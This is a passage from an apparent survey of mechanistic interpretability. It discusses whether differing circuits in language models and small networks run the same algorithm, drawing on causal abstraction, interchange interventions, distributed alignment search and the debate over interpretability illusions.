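If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit gives mostly the same answers as the 26-head IOI circuit but runs a different algorithm. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because a circuit only has to rank one name above the other, and it can do so while making both names less likely.

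### Several circuits or several pathways?

Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why a model might yield different circuits for one task. The search may be unstable and select different edges each time. Several small subgraphs may each be enough for the task. Or the model may contain real redundancy, with independent pathways.

Their results directly support instability. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for the same band. Yet across the five models, a circuit found on one dataset had between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original accuracy on another. Part of the explanation is that when two edges can stand in for each other, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so a small change in the prompts can decide which one remains.

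Transfer between bands supports the idea that several subgraphs are each sufficient, which exhaustive searches have also found in toy networks. The results are also compatible with real redundancy but don't establish it. Makou and colleagues say that establishing redundancy would take experiments that disable several of the circuits.

A sufficient subgraph need not be an independent pathway. Suppose four heads each add one unit to the score of the right answer, and the model outputs that answer if the heads add at least two units in total. Any two heads form a sufficient circuit, so a search could return six different two-head circuits, some with no heads in common. But in the intact model, all four heads contribute together in a single mechanism.

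Backup heads are a clearer case of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled GPT-2 small's regular name movers, backup name movers took over much of their function. Makou and colleagues also cite a study of Meta's Llama-2 7B in which several pathways write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. Each pathway collects the answer from a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning so far.

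Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups, because they are already active when the model runs normally. Their evidence comes from runs in which they set over 95% of the edges to zero, so it doesn't show how much the intact model relies on each circuit. Another result counts against the circuits being independent. When they removed either IOI circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only about 46% of the time, although it still contained over 90% of the other circuit's edges. An independent circuit should have kept working. Perhaps both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or the remaining parts of the model interfere.

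#### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's answers. They assume that each edge contributes additively to the output, that the network has no normalisation layers, and that the model's preferred answer leads by at least some margin. They also assume that two edge sets with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution, and that removing the other edges changes the output by less than half the margin. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion that both circuits produce the model's answers.

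A counting argument gives conditions under which such edge sets must exist. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If each output value can fall into one of 100 distinguishable intervals, 24 values allow more combinations than there are circuits. A task with hundreds of prompts has many more values, so the argument no longer guarantees a matching pair, although one may still exist. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the matching circuits reach their outputs by the same steps.

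### Swapping groups of components

Researchers can compare the steps in two circuits more directly by dividing the circuits into matching stages and swapping one stage at a time. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this with three models that accept both images and text. They wrote text and image versions of five tasks, such as counting objects and doing arithmetic. They split each circuit by position into parts for the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question, and the final position, where the model produces the answer.

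The text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The researchers rescaled the similarity of each part so that random circuits would score 0 and identical ones 1. The data parts scored close to 0, the question parts 0.12 and the answer parts 0.38.

To test the question parts, they replaced the text circuit's question part with the image circuit's and measured faithfulness on text prompts. They also made the opposite swap on image prompts and averaged the results. As a baseline, they swapped in the same number of random components. Swapping the question or answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, despite the low overlap, but swapping the data parts greatly reduced it.

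This kind of swap changes which components stay intact, and the borrowed components process the new prompt with their usual weights. It shows that components chosen for images can also handle the question on text prompts, though the steps inside each part could still differ.

Another experiment suggests that the later stages are suited to similar input in both versions. Nikankin and colleagues found that the representations of images come to resemble those of text only in later layers. When they copied these late representations back into earlier layers, the accuracy gap between the image and text tasks shrank by about a third on average.

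#### Describing a box and putting something in it

Swaps and overlap scores can rank the parts of a circuit differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that list the contents of several boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), add an object with an instruction ("Put the watch into Box 1"), and end with "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, a Meta code model, they traced one circuit for the object in the description and another for the object in the "Put" instruction, each with four groups of heads.

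| Group | What its heads do | Heads in the description and "Put" circuits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Record the object's position at the first mention of its box | 10 and 21 | Little |
| C | Pass that position to the box number in the final phrase | 25 and 40 | Little |
| B | Bring the position to the end of the prompt | 26 and 20 | Substantial |
| A | Attend to the object and raise its score | 45 and 37 | Most |

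The researchers replaced one group at a time with the corresponding group from the other circuit, then checked how often each object was among the model's top two predictions. Swapping group D gave the best results, even though the two circuits' versions of it shared very few heads. The heads that link an object to a box in a description are therefore mostly different from those that do it in an instruction, but they can replace each other. In Gemma 2 2B, swaps worked well for every group except C, and group D again had little overlap.

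The full models often get this task wrong. CodeLlama-13B listed exactly the right objects only about 19% of the time, usually because it named one object and left out the other. For the circuit analysis, the researchers kept only prompts on which its first prediction was correct.

### Swapping the values that components carry

Exchanging activations tests, more specifically, whether the later parts of the model can use an intermediate result from another run. Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with its value from a prompt in another frequency band, and measured how often the model gave the second prompt's target. This interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was at least 0.94 in the four larger models. The IIA for swaps between bands was within 0.004 of the IIA for swaps within a band.

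These figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in every model, such as layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. In the first three layers, the swap never transferred the target. The swap replaces the entire residual stream at the end of the prompt, which by the late layers probably contains the answer itself. A model with two quite different ways of copying would therefore also pass, as long as both wrote the answer in the same format. One could check this by swapping between the known routes in the small two-rule transformers. If those swaps also succeed, the test can't distinguish mechanisms.

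The shared previous-token and induction heads are therefore better evidence for shared steps than the high IIA. Makou and colleagues did find one difference between bands, in timing. The models' predictions settled 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words, but 78% to 90% of the way through for rare ones. The researchers could not explain the delay.

Tang and colleagues made a second prompt with the same kinds of phrases in a different order and with different objects. They copied the model's middle-layer activations at the final token of this prompt into its run on the original prompt. The model then named the objects at the corresponding places in the original prompt. The activations must therefore carry an object's position, because copying its identity would have made the model name an object from the second prompt.

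They then searched for a small set of directions that carries this position for objects in descriptions. The same directions worked equally well for objects in "Put" instructions, and directions found for "Put" also worked for descriptions. The two circuits use different heads in their early stages but pass on the same kind of intermediate value in the same format. This is good evidence that they share a step as well as an output.

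#### Borrowing a shift from another cycle

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether an intermediate result can also be useful on another task. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through seven kinds of cycle, including weekdays, months and clock positions. For each cycle, they found a small set of neurons in one MLP layer that was enough for the task while the rest of the model stayed active. The median Jaccard similarity between the sets was 0.122.

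Suppose the weekday circuit is the donor and months are the target. The researchers ran a month prompt with the weekday circuit's neurons set to zero. They ran it again with those neurons set to their values from a weekday prompt at a similar point in its cycle. They scored the repair as

restoration = (M_patched − M_ablated) / (M_full − M_ablated)

where M is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. A score of 1 means that the borrowed activations repaired all the damage. Donor prompts with the same shift as the target, such as two steps forward in both, scored 0.651 higher on average than donor prompts with a different shift. The 95% confidence interval was 0.474 to 0.838.

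Despite the low overlap between the circuits, this result may show one set of neurons serving both tasks rather than two sets doing the same job. The researchers ablated and refilled only the weekday circuit's neurons and never removed the month circuit. They also excluded prompts on which the ablation did little damage, so in the remaining cases the weekday circuit's neurons mattered for the month task, even though the search had left most of them out of the month circuit.

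A donor prompt with a different shift also leads to a different place on its circle, so some of the difference in repair could come from where the answer lies rather than from the shift. Only three of the seven circuits stayed above the researchers' 80% sufficiency threshold on new prompt wordings. A finer measure of how similarly two circuits move points around the circle was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how well their activations transferred. Desai and Pendharkar conclude that the circuits are compatible when their shifts match, but say they have not established that circuits with similar geometry are equivalent in general.

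## How does causal abstraction define the same algorithm?

Causal abstraction defines what it means for two circuits to run the same algorithm, while overlap, transfer and swapped components give only indirect evidence that they do. A network runs an algorithm if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Two circuits run the same algorithm if a single algorithm meets this condition for both.

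### Causal models and alignment maps

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus one mechanism per variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. For example, an algorithm that adds three numbers a, b and c could have these two mechanisms:

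P = a + b

O = P + c

Here P is an intermediate variable and O is the output. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If we set P to 9, P no longer depends on a and b, and O becomes 9 + c.

A neural network fits the same description. Its variables are the activations, and its weights and activation functions supply the mechanisms.

An alignment map connects the two models. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups, and ignores any activations left over. For each group, it also has a function that translates the activations into a value of the variable, such as the number 9. Together, these functions translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call this translation τ, and call the matching translation of interventions ω. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention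 I that ω can translate,

τ(network's state after I) = algorithm's state after ω(I)

Causal abstraction requires two procedures to end in the same state. In one, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. In the other, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the network must give the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

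### Two ways to add three numbers

An algorithm can add a + b first and then c, or b + c first and then a. Both orders give the same output on every input, so we can't learn which one a network uses by testing its behaviour, but we can by swapping in the intermediate value from another input and checking how the output changes.

Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source.

| | a + b first | b + c first |
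|---|---|---|
| Output on the base | (1 + 2) + 3 = 6 | 1 + (2 + 3) = 6 |
| Output on the source | (4 + 5) + 9 = 18 | 4 + (5 + 9) = 18 |
| Intermediate value on the source | 4 + 5 = 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Output on the base after the swap | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

Suppose a researcher suspects that a group of activations holds the partial sum. They run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the group with its values from the run on (4, 5, 9), and read the output. An output of 12 is consistent with the group holding a + b, since 9 + 3 = 12, while 15 is consistent with b + c, since 1 + 14 = 15. Any other output is evidence against both hypotheses for that group.

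The swap separates the two orders only for some choices of numbers. This example is adapted from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which illustrates the first order with the source (4, 5, 6). With that source, the first order gives 9 + 3 = 12 and the second gives 1 + 11 = 12. For a base (a, b, c) and a source (a′, b′, c′), the first order gives a′ + b′ + c and the second gives a + b′ + c′. These are equal whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source.

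When each number ranges from 1 to 10, this happens for 67,000 of the million possible pairs, or 6.7%. If a researcher tested only those pairs on a network that adds a and b first, both orders would get a perfect score.

### What researchers relax in practice

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, since a single failed intervention refutes it. It also covers far more interventions than anyone could run.

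Researchers therefore usually use only interchange interventions, because an arbitrary setting of the activations may not correspond to any value in the algorithm. Activations from a real source input do correspond to one, and running the algorithm on the same input shows which value they should stand for.

Even then, the number of swaps grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable. Swapping both intermediate variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. For larger tasks, researchers have to test a sample of the combinations.

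Causal abstraction can also be approximate. In the general version, the researcher chooses a measure of how close two states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one such choice, and it compares only the outputs, not the other variables. If every input served as its own source, IIA would be ordinary accuracy, so only pairs in which the source and base differ provide evidence about intermediate steps.

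### Distributed alignment search

A network may not store a variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes AND. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which gives the correct result for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ separately and then checks that both are 1.

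With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the variable for x₁ changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If h₁ stands for x₁, the same swap in the network combines 0.60 from the source with 0.94 from the base. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false" and the test fails.

We can instead rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees before swapping. The new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, so replacing the first one turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). After we rotate forward again, the hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". Every other swap works too. The algorithm therefore does abstract this network, but its variables lie along directions that combine both neurons.

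The AND network that failed six of 32 swaps has a similar problem. A linear map, though not a pure rotation, recovers its two inputs exactly, and the network passes every swap with that map without further training.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically.

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
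2. Start with any k perpendicular directions of length 1 in the layer's activation space, and make them the columns of a matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and replace only the part of the base activations that lies along those directions: h_new = h_base + R · Rᵀ · (h_source − h_base).
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the two closer, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.
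6. Compute IIA with the final R, preferably on pairs that the search has not used.

Researchers originally had to choose the number of dimensions, k, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. The restriction to rotations is important because unrestricted maps can fit almost any network to any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

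#### Has the network computed the value yet?

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used DAS on two trained networks and found perfect IIA in both. The first was a small network that solved hierarchical equality. The proposed algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match and then compares the two results. The second was a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "mammal" instead of "dog". The algorithm's intermediate variable was whether the first word implies the second.

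The two networks scored equally but were doing different things. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace into one part for each word. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the swaps succeeded even though the model had not yet computed the relation at that point. In the equality network, the subspace represented only whether the items matched, and the researchers couldn't split it into one part for each item.

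The addition example has the same weakness. If a subspace stores a and b separately, swapping it replaces both, and the output is a′ + b′ + c, just as it would be if the subspace stored their sum. To show that the network has already added the two numbers, a researcher also has to show that no part of the subspace encodes a alone.

#### Three-number addition in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition experiment on a real transformer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They then used DAS at each of the 12 layers to look for seven quantities: each number, the sum of each pair, and the total.

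Pîslar and colleagues could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, but none fitted perfectly. The model therefore leans towards adding a and b first but does not follow that order exactly. They suggest that a + b has an advantage because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes b it can attend to a but not to c.

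Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the sum of the three numbers was perfect at every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. A subspace that encodes the whole input also determines the answer, so we can't tell from this score how the model adds.

The partial scores are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. They suspect that GPT-2 is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. So they combine several algorithms, assigning each input to one whose swaps worked, or to the uninformative "total" algorithm if none did.

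They tried this on a second task, evaluating true-or-false expressions with 64 possible inputs. When they required perfect IIA, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. These figures probably make the combined algorithms look somewhat better than they are, because the method groups inputs by whether their swaps succeed, and the inputs in a group may have nothing else in common.

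At an IIA cutoff of only 80%, every algorithm compared on this task covered all the inputs, so the cutoff couldn't separate them. This is probably because a wrong algorithm will often predict the right answer when there are only two possible answers. A given IIA is stronger evidence for an algorithm when the task has many possible outputs and the rival algorithms usually disagree.

### Causal scrubbing

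Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a related test of whether the output stays the same when activations are replaced. The researcher again matches parts of the network to variables of an algorithm, then replaces each part's activations with those from a random input that gives the matching variable the *same* value. The researcher also replaces activations outside the proposed circuit, using random inputs without this restriction.

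Suppose the input is (1, 2, 3) and the researcher thinks a group of activations holds a + b, which is 3. They could replace those activations with the ones from a run on (2, 1, 8), where a + b is also 3. If they are right about this group and the rest of the circuit, the network still answers 6. If the group really holds b + c, the replacement changes its value from 5 to 9, and the answer will generally be wrong. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after the replacements.

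Geiger and colleagues class causal scrubbing as a kind of ablation. Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm to choose replacement inputs but never intervenes on the algorithm. It therefore tests whether the circuit behaves the same after changes that should make no difference, whereas an interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect.

### Applying the definition to two circuits

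Two circuits run the same algorithm, at the level of a given algorithm H, if H is a causal abstraction of both, each under some alignment map. The maps can differ, so one circuit may store a partial sum in layer 5 and the other in layer 9, with no heads in common.

Sharing heads is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two circuits to run the same algorithm. To show that they do, a researcher needs a written algorithm with explicit intermediate variables and an alignment map for each circuit. The researcher then needs to swap the value of every intermediate variable in both circuits and check that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions, using inputs on which rival algorithms would give different outputs. A list of shared heads may suggest where to look for the variables, but it can't replace these tests.

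Faithfulness can't replace them either. Geiger and colleagues show that the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness corresponds to a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. None of these represents a step inside the circuit.

Two circuits can share all or most of their parts and still not match under this definition. The algorithm "output true if both inputs are 1" abstracts the AND/OR unit when c = 0 but not when c = 1. An algorithm with a variable for "the position to suppress" might abstract the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium but not the Colored Objects circuit, though Merullo and colleagues didn't measure IIA on either task. Tang and colleagues found that their two box-tracking circuits use the same directions for an object's position, which the definition doesn't require.

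### Coarser and finer algorithms

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. They illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly passing through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Dropping the variables for individual comparisons leaves an algorithm that describes only the list after each pass. Merging the passes and keeping only their final result leaves an algorithm that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one. At that level, bubble sort is the same as any other correct sorting method.

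Causal abstraction is transitive, so if H abstracts two circuits, any coarser algorithm that abstracts H also abstracts both of them. But circuits that match at a coarse level may differ once we add a variable to the algorithm.

The coarsest useful algorithm has only an input and an output. It has no intermediate variable to swap, so it abstracts every circuit that gives the right outputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses this fact to prove that two models with equal outputs on a task always have a shared abstraction. If any shared abstraction were enough, "the same algorithm" would mean only functional equivalence, so the definition must also specify which variables the algorithm has.

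At the other extreme, every circuit is an abstraction of itself. If H includes every activation and its exact mechanism, a circuit matches only copies of itself, perhaps with the parts relabelled. For three-number addition, the possibilities look like this.

| Intermediate variables in H | Circuits that H abstracts |
|---|---|
| None | All circuits that add correctly |
| a + b | Circuits in which some part can be swapped as if it held a + b |
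| Every activation of one particular circuit | That circuit and its exact copies |

Sun and Toneva give an example with more levels. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and then test it in different ways, for instance by checking that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. All six match at the level of inputs and outputs. If the abstraction includes a variable for the sorted list, the four sorting programs still match one another, but the other two don't match them. If it includes variables for the later tests, the four sorting programs no longer match one another either.

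Researchers should therefore choose the level before they compare circuits. Otherwise they can turn any failed comparison into a match by dropping the variables whose swaps failed, as long as the outputs agree. The right level depends on the question. If the question is whether two circuits add numbers in the same order, H needs a variable for the partial sum, because the two orders differ only there.

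## Can several algorithms fit one network equally well?

A network can pass the tests of causal abstraction for more than one algorithm. It can also pass for a single algorithm under several alignment maps, each placing the algorithm's variables in different parts of the network. Some of these descriptions are just coarser or finer versions of one another, which is harmless, but researchers have also found descriptions at the same level that conflict.

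### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search completely. They trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They searched this network in two ways.

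The first search started from circuits. For every subgraph of the network, the researchers deleted everything outside it and kept the subgraph if it still computed XOR without errors. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate. In a reading, every neuron has a cutoff, activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0, and some gate, such as AND or OR, must give each neuron's value from the values of the neurons that feed it.

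The second search started from algorithms. The researchers listed ways to build XOR from simpler gates, tried assigning the gates to different sets of neurons, and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

| What could vary | Number found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Circuits that make no errors | 85 |
| Readings of a single circuit | 536 on average |
| Algorithms with an IIA of 1 | Both of the two tested |
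| Ways to place those algorithms in the network | 159 for the two together |

Searches in language models also find many circuits for one task, but the search method might be causing that result. In this study the researchers checked every circuit, so the search method can't explain why they found 85.

### Two readings of one circuit

For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer, P and Q. In one interpretation, P computes NAND (false only when both inputs are 1) and Q computes NOR (true only when both inputs are 0). In another, the two functions are swapped.

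Both readings work because P has more than two levels of activation, and the cutoff can go in either gap.

| Inputs | Activation of P | Value with cutoff −0.003 (NAND) | Value with cutoff 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Between the cutoffs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

Q has the same pattern, with cutoffs of 0.230 for NAND and 0.693 for NOR. In both readings, a neuron in the next layer computes "NAND implies NOR", which is false only when exactly one input is 1. The output neuron negates this to give XOR.

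The two readings use the same formula but assign different functions to P and Q. Both fit all the activations that ordinary inputs produce, so we can't tell them apart by watching the network run, but we can with an interchange intervention. For example, we can use (0, 1) as the base, where the output is 1, and replace P's activation with its value on (0, 0). If P computes NAND, its value was 1 and stays 1, so the output should stay 1. If P computes NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should become 0.

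The algorithm-first search also covered this network, and its results favour the second reading. It found 12 alignments with an IIA of 1. All 12 use Q for AND or its negation, and those that include P use it for OR or its negation. However, the search made these swaps in the full network, and the circuit might respond differently by itself.

The swaps still left four formulas for XOR, but these amount to two algorithms. Each algorithm has two versions, one storing the negations of the values that the other stores. One of the algorithms also checks "A or B" a second time, after the network has already worked out the answer. The 24 readings include near-duplicates as well, some of which differ only in how the output neuron would treat a combination of values that never occurs. The totals therefore exaggerate how many substantially different explanations there are, but there is still more than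 one.

### Network size, training and number of tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments with an IIA of 1 rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The true number of circuit readings is higher because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

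Continuing training to a very low loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms with an IIA of 1, but not the number of circuits. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of error-free circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of readings per network from 107,000 to 285,000.

Training one network on several functions at once helped more. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected the drop, since a network trained on more functions has fewer neurons to spare for each one.

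*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, and as tasks got simpler, a single causal pathway had more redundant circuits. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness.

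These results suggest opposite predictions for language models, which are far larger than the toy networks but also learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. Nobody has done an exhaustive search on a language model, so it isn't known whether size or the number of tasks has the larger effect.

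### Patches that open an unused pathway

Méloux and colleagues assigned variables to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can choose any direction in activation space, which creates another way for a misleading description to pass. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units and its output are

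h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies the input x to the output through h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and they call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, replacing h₃ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. We can also patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two inputs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch spreads the difference over both units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works as well as the first, even though h₂ is always 0 on ordinary inputs.

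Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). They used DAS to find a single direction that encodes whether the correct name comes first or second. In one search, they looked inside the MLP block of layer 8, which contributes little to the known circuit. They then measured how much a patch reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct name.

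Replacing the block's entire activation did not reduce the margin, but patching along the DAS direction reduced it by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the block have no effect on its output, because the matrix that follows maps them to zero. When the researchers removed the direction's component in those dimensions and patched along the rest, the margin fell by only 13.5%. They conclude that the original patch worked mainly by activating a dormant pathway. Patching along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have already written the position, reduced the margin by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the corresponding part of that direction made little difference.

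Another possible explanation is that the block contains two signals about the position that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

#### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the evidence and to the word "illusion". The patch inside the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. In their own work on a larger model, IIA was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so patching one matters if it removes half the margin, even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.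 That is a fair defence of their measure, but an IIA of 4.2% is too low to justify accepting an algorithm, so the GPT-2 result is weak evidence that dormant pathways produce convincing alignments in practice.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for dormant pathways rejects good directions. They apply it to h₃, the unit that carries the input. Removing the part of this direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But a patch along a direction should use a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Correcting the length brings the output to 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say the correction would make the result worse.

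The direction that combines h₁ and h₂ also passes the test. The output depends only on the direction 2h₂ + h₃, and removing the part of each candidate that the output ignores leaves that same direction in both cases. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test separates real pathways from dormant ones.

They argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so a good description of the network may include such directions. They treat the copying network as having two correct descriptions, much as x − x + x copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues partly agree. They note that rotating this network's hidden units can make the "dormant" route the ordinary one, but that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. Whether a pathway counts as dormant therefore depends partly on which parts of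 the network we treat as separate.

### Alignment maps without limits

DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can instead be any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions.

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts and all digital images can.
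2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

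The proof builds a suitable map. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and we want to show that it adds a and b first, whether or not it does. As before, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9).

1. The map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. Reserve one coordinate for a + b.
2. A numbered list of inputs produces only a numbered list of activation vectors, but a coordinate can take far more values than any such list can hold. The map can therefore give every activation vector its own value in every coordinate, so that each coordinate by itself identifies the input.
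3. Swap the reserved coordinate from the source into the base. No ordinary input produces this combination, but it reveals that one coordinate came from (4, 5, 9) and the others from (1, 2, 3). The algorithm's answer must be 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Translate the combination back into an activation vector from which the rest of the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that there is one. Slightly different vectors give the same output, so there are always unused ones to choose from.
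5. Do this for every possible swap, one layer at a time.

If we had wanted to show that the network adds b + c first, we would have used a vector in step 4 that leads to 15, without changing the network. The map itself computes the algorithm's answer and then makes the network output it.

#### Can researchers find such maps in practice?

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that they can be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated earlier DAS experiments with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task was hierarchical equality, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. With rotations, the two intermediate comparisons aligned well with early layers but much less well with the third. With non-linear maps, they aligned almost perfectly with every layer, so the results no longer showed where the network computes them. Non-linear maps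 also gave an IIA above 80% in networks with random weights.

The exception was an algorithm that stores the first item unchanged, whose IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full training set of 1.28 million, probably because the map was too small to learn such a complicated function.

For IOI, the proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps with perfect IIA for untrained Pythia models of four sizes. These models can't do the task, so the theorem's fifth assumption fails and the maps must have learned much of the task themselves. In Pythia-410M, which began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. The IIA for rotations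 rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task has two equivalent formulas, "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)", where each letter stands for whether two items match. The researchers trained some networks to store the intermediate values of the first formula, and others to store those of the second. With rotations, the formula a network was trained on had perfect IIA in the layer they had trained, while the other formula scored about 0.75 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both groups.

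### Ways to narrow the choice

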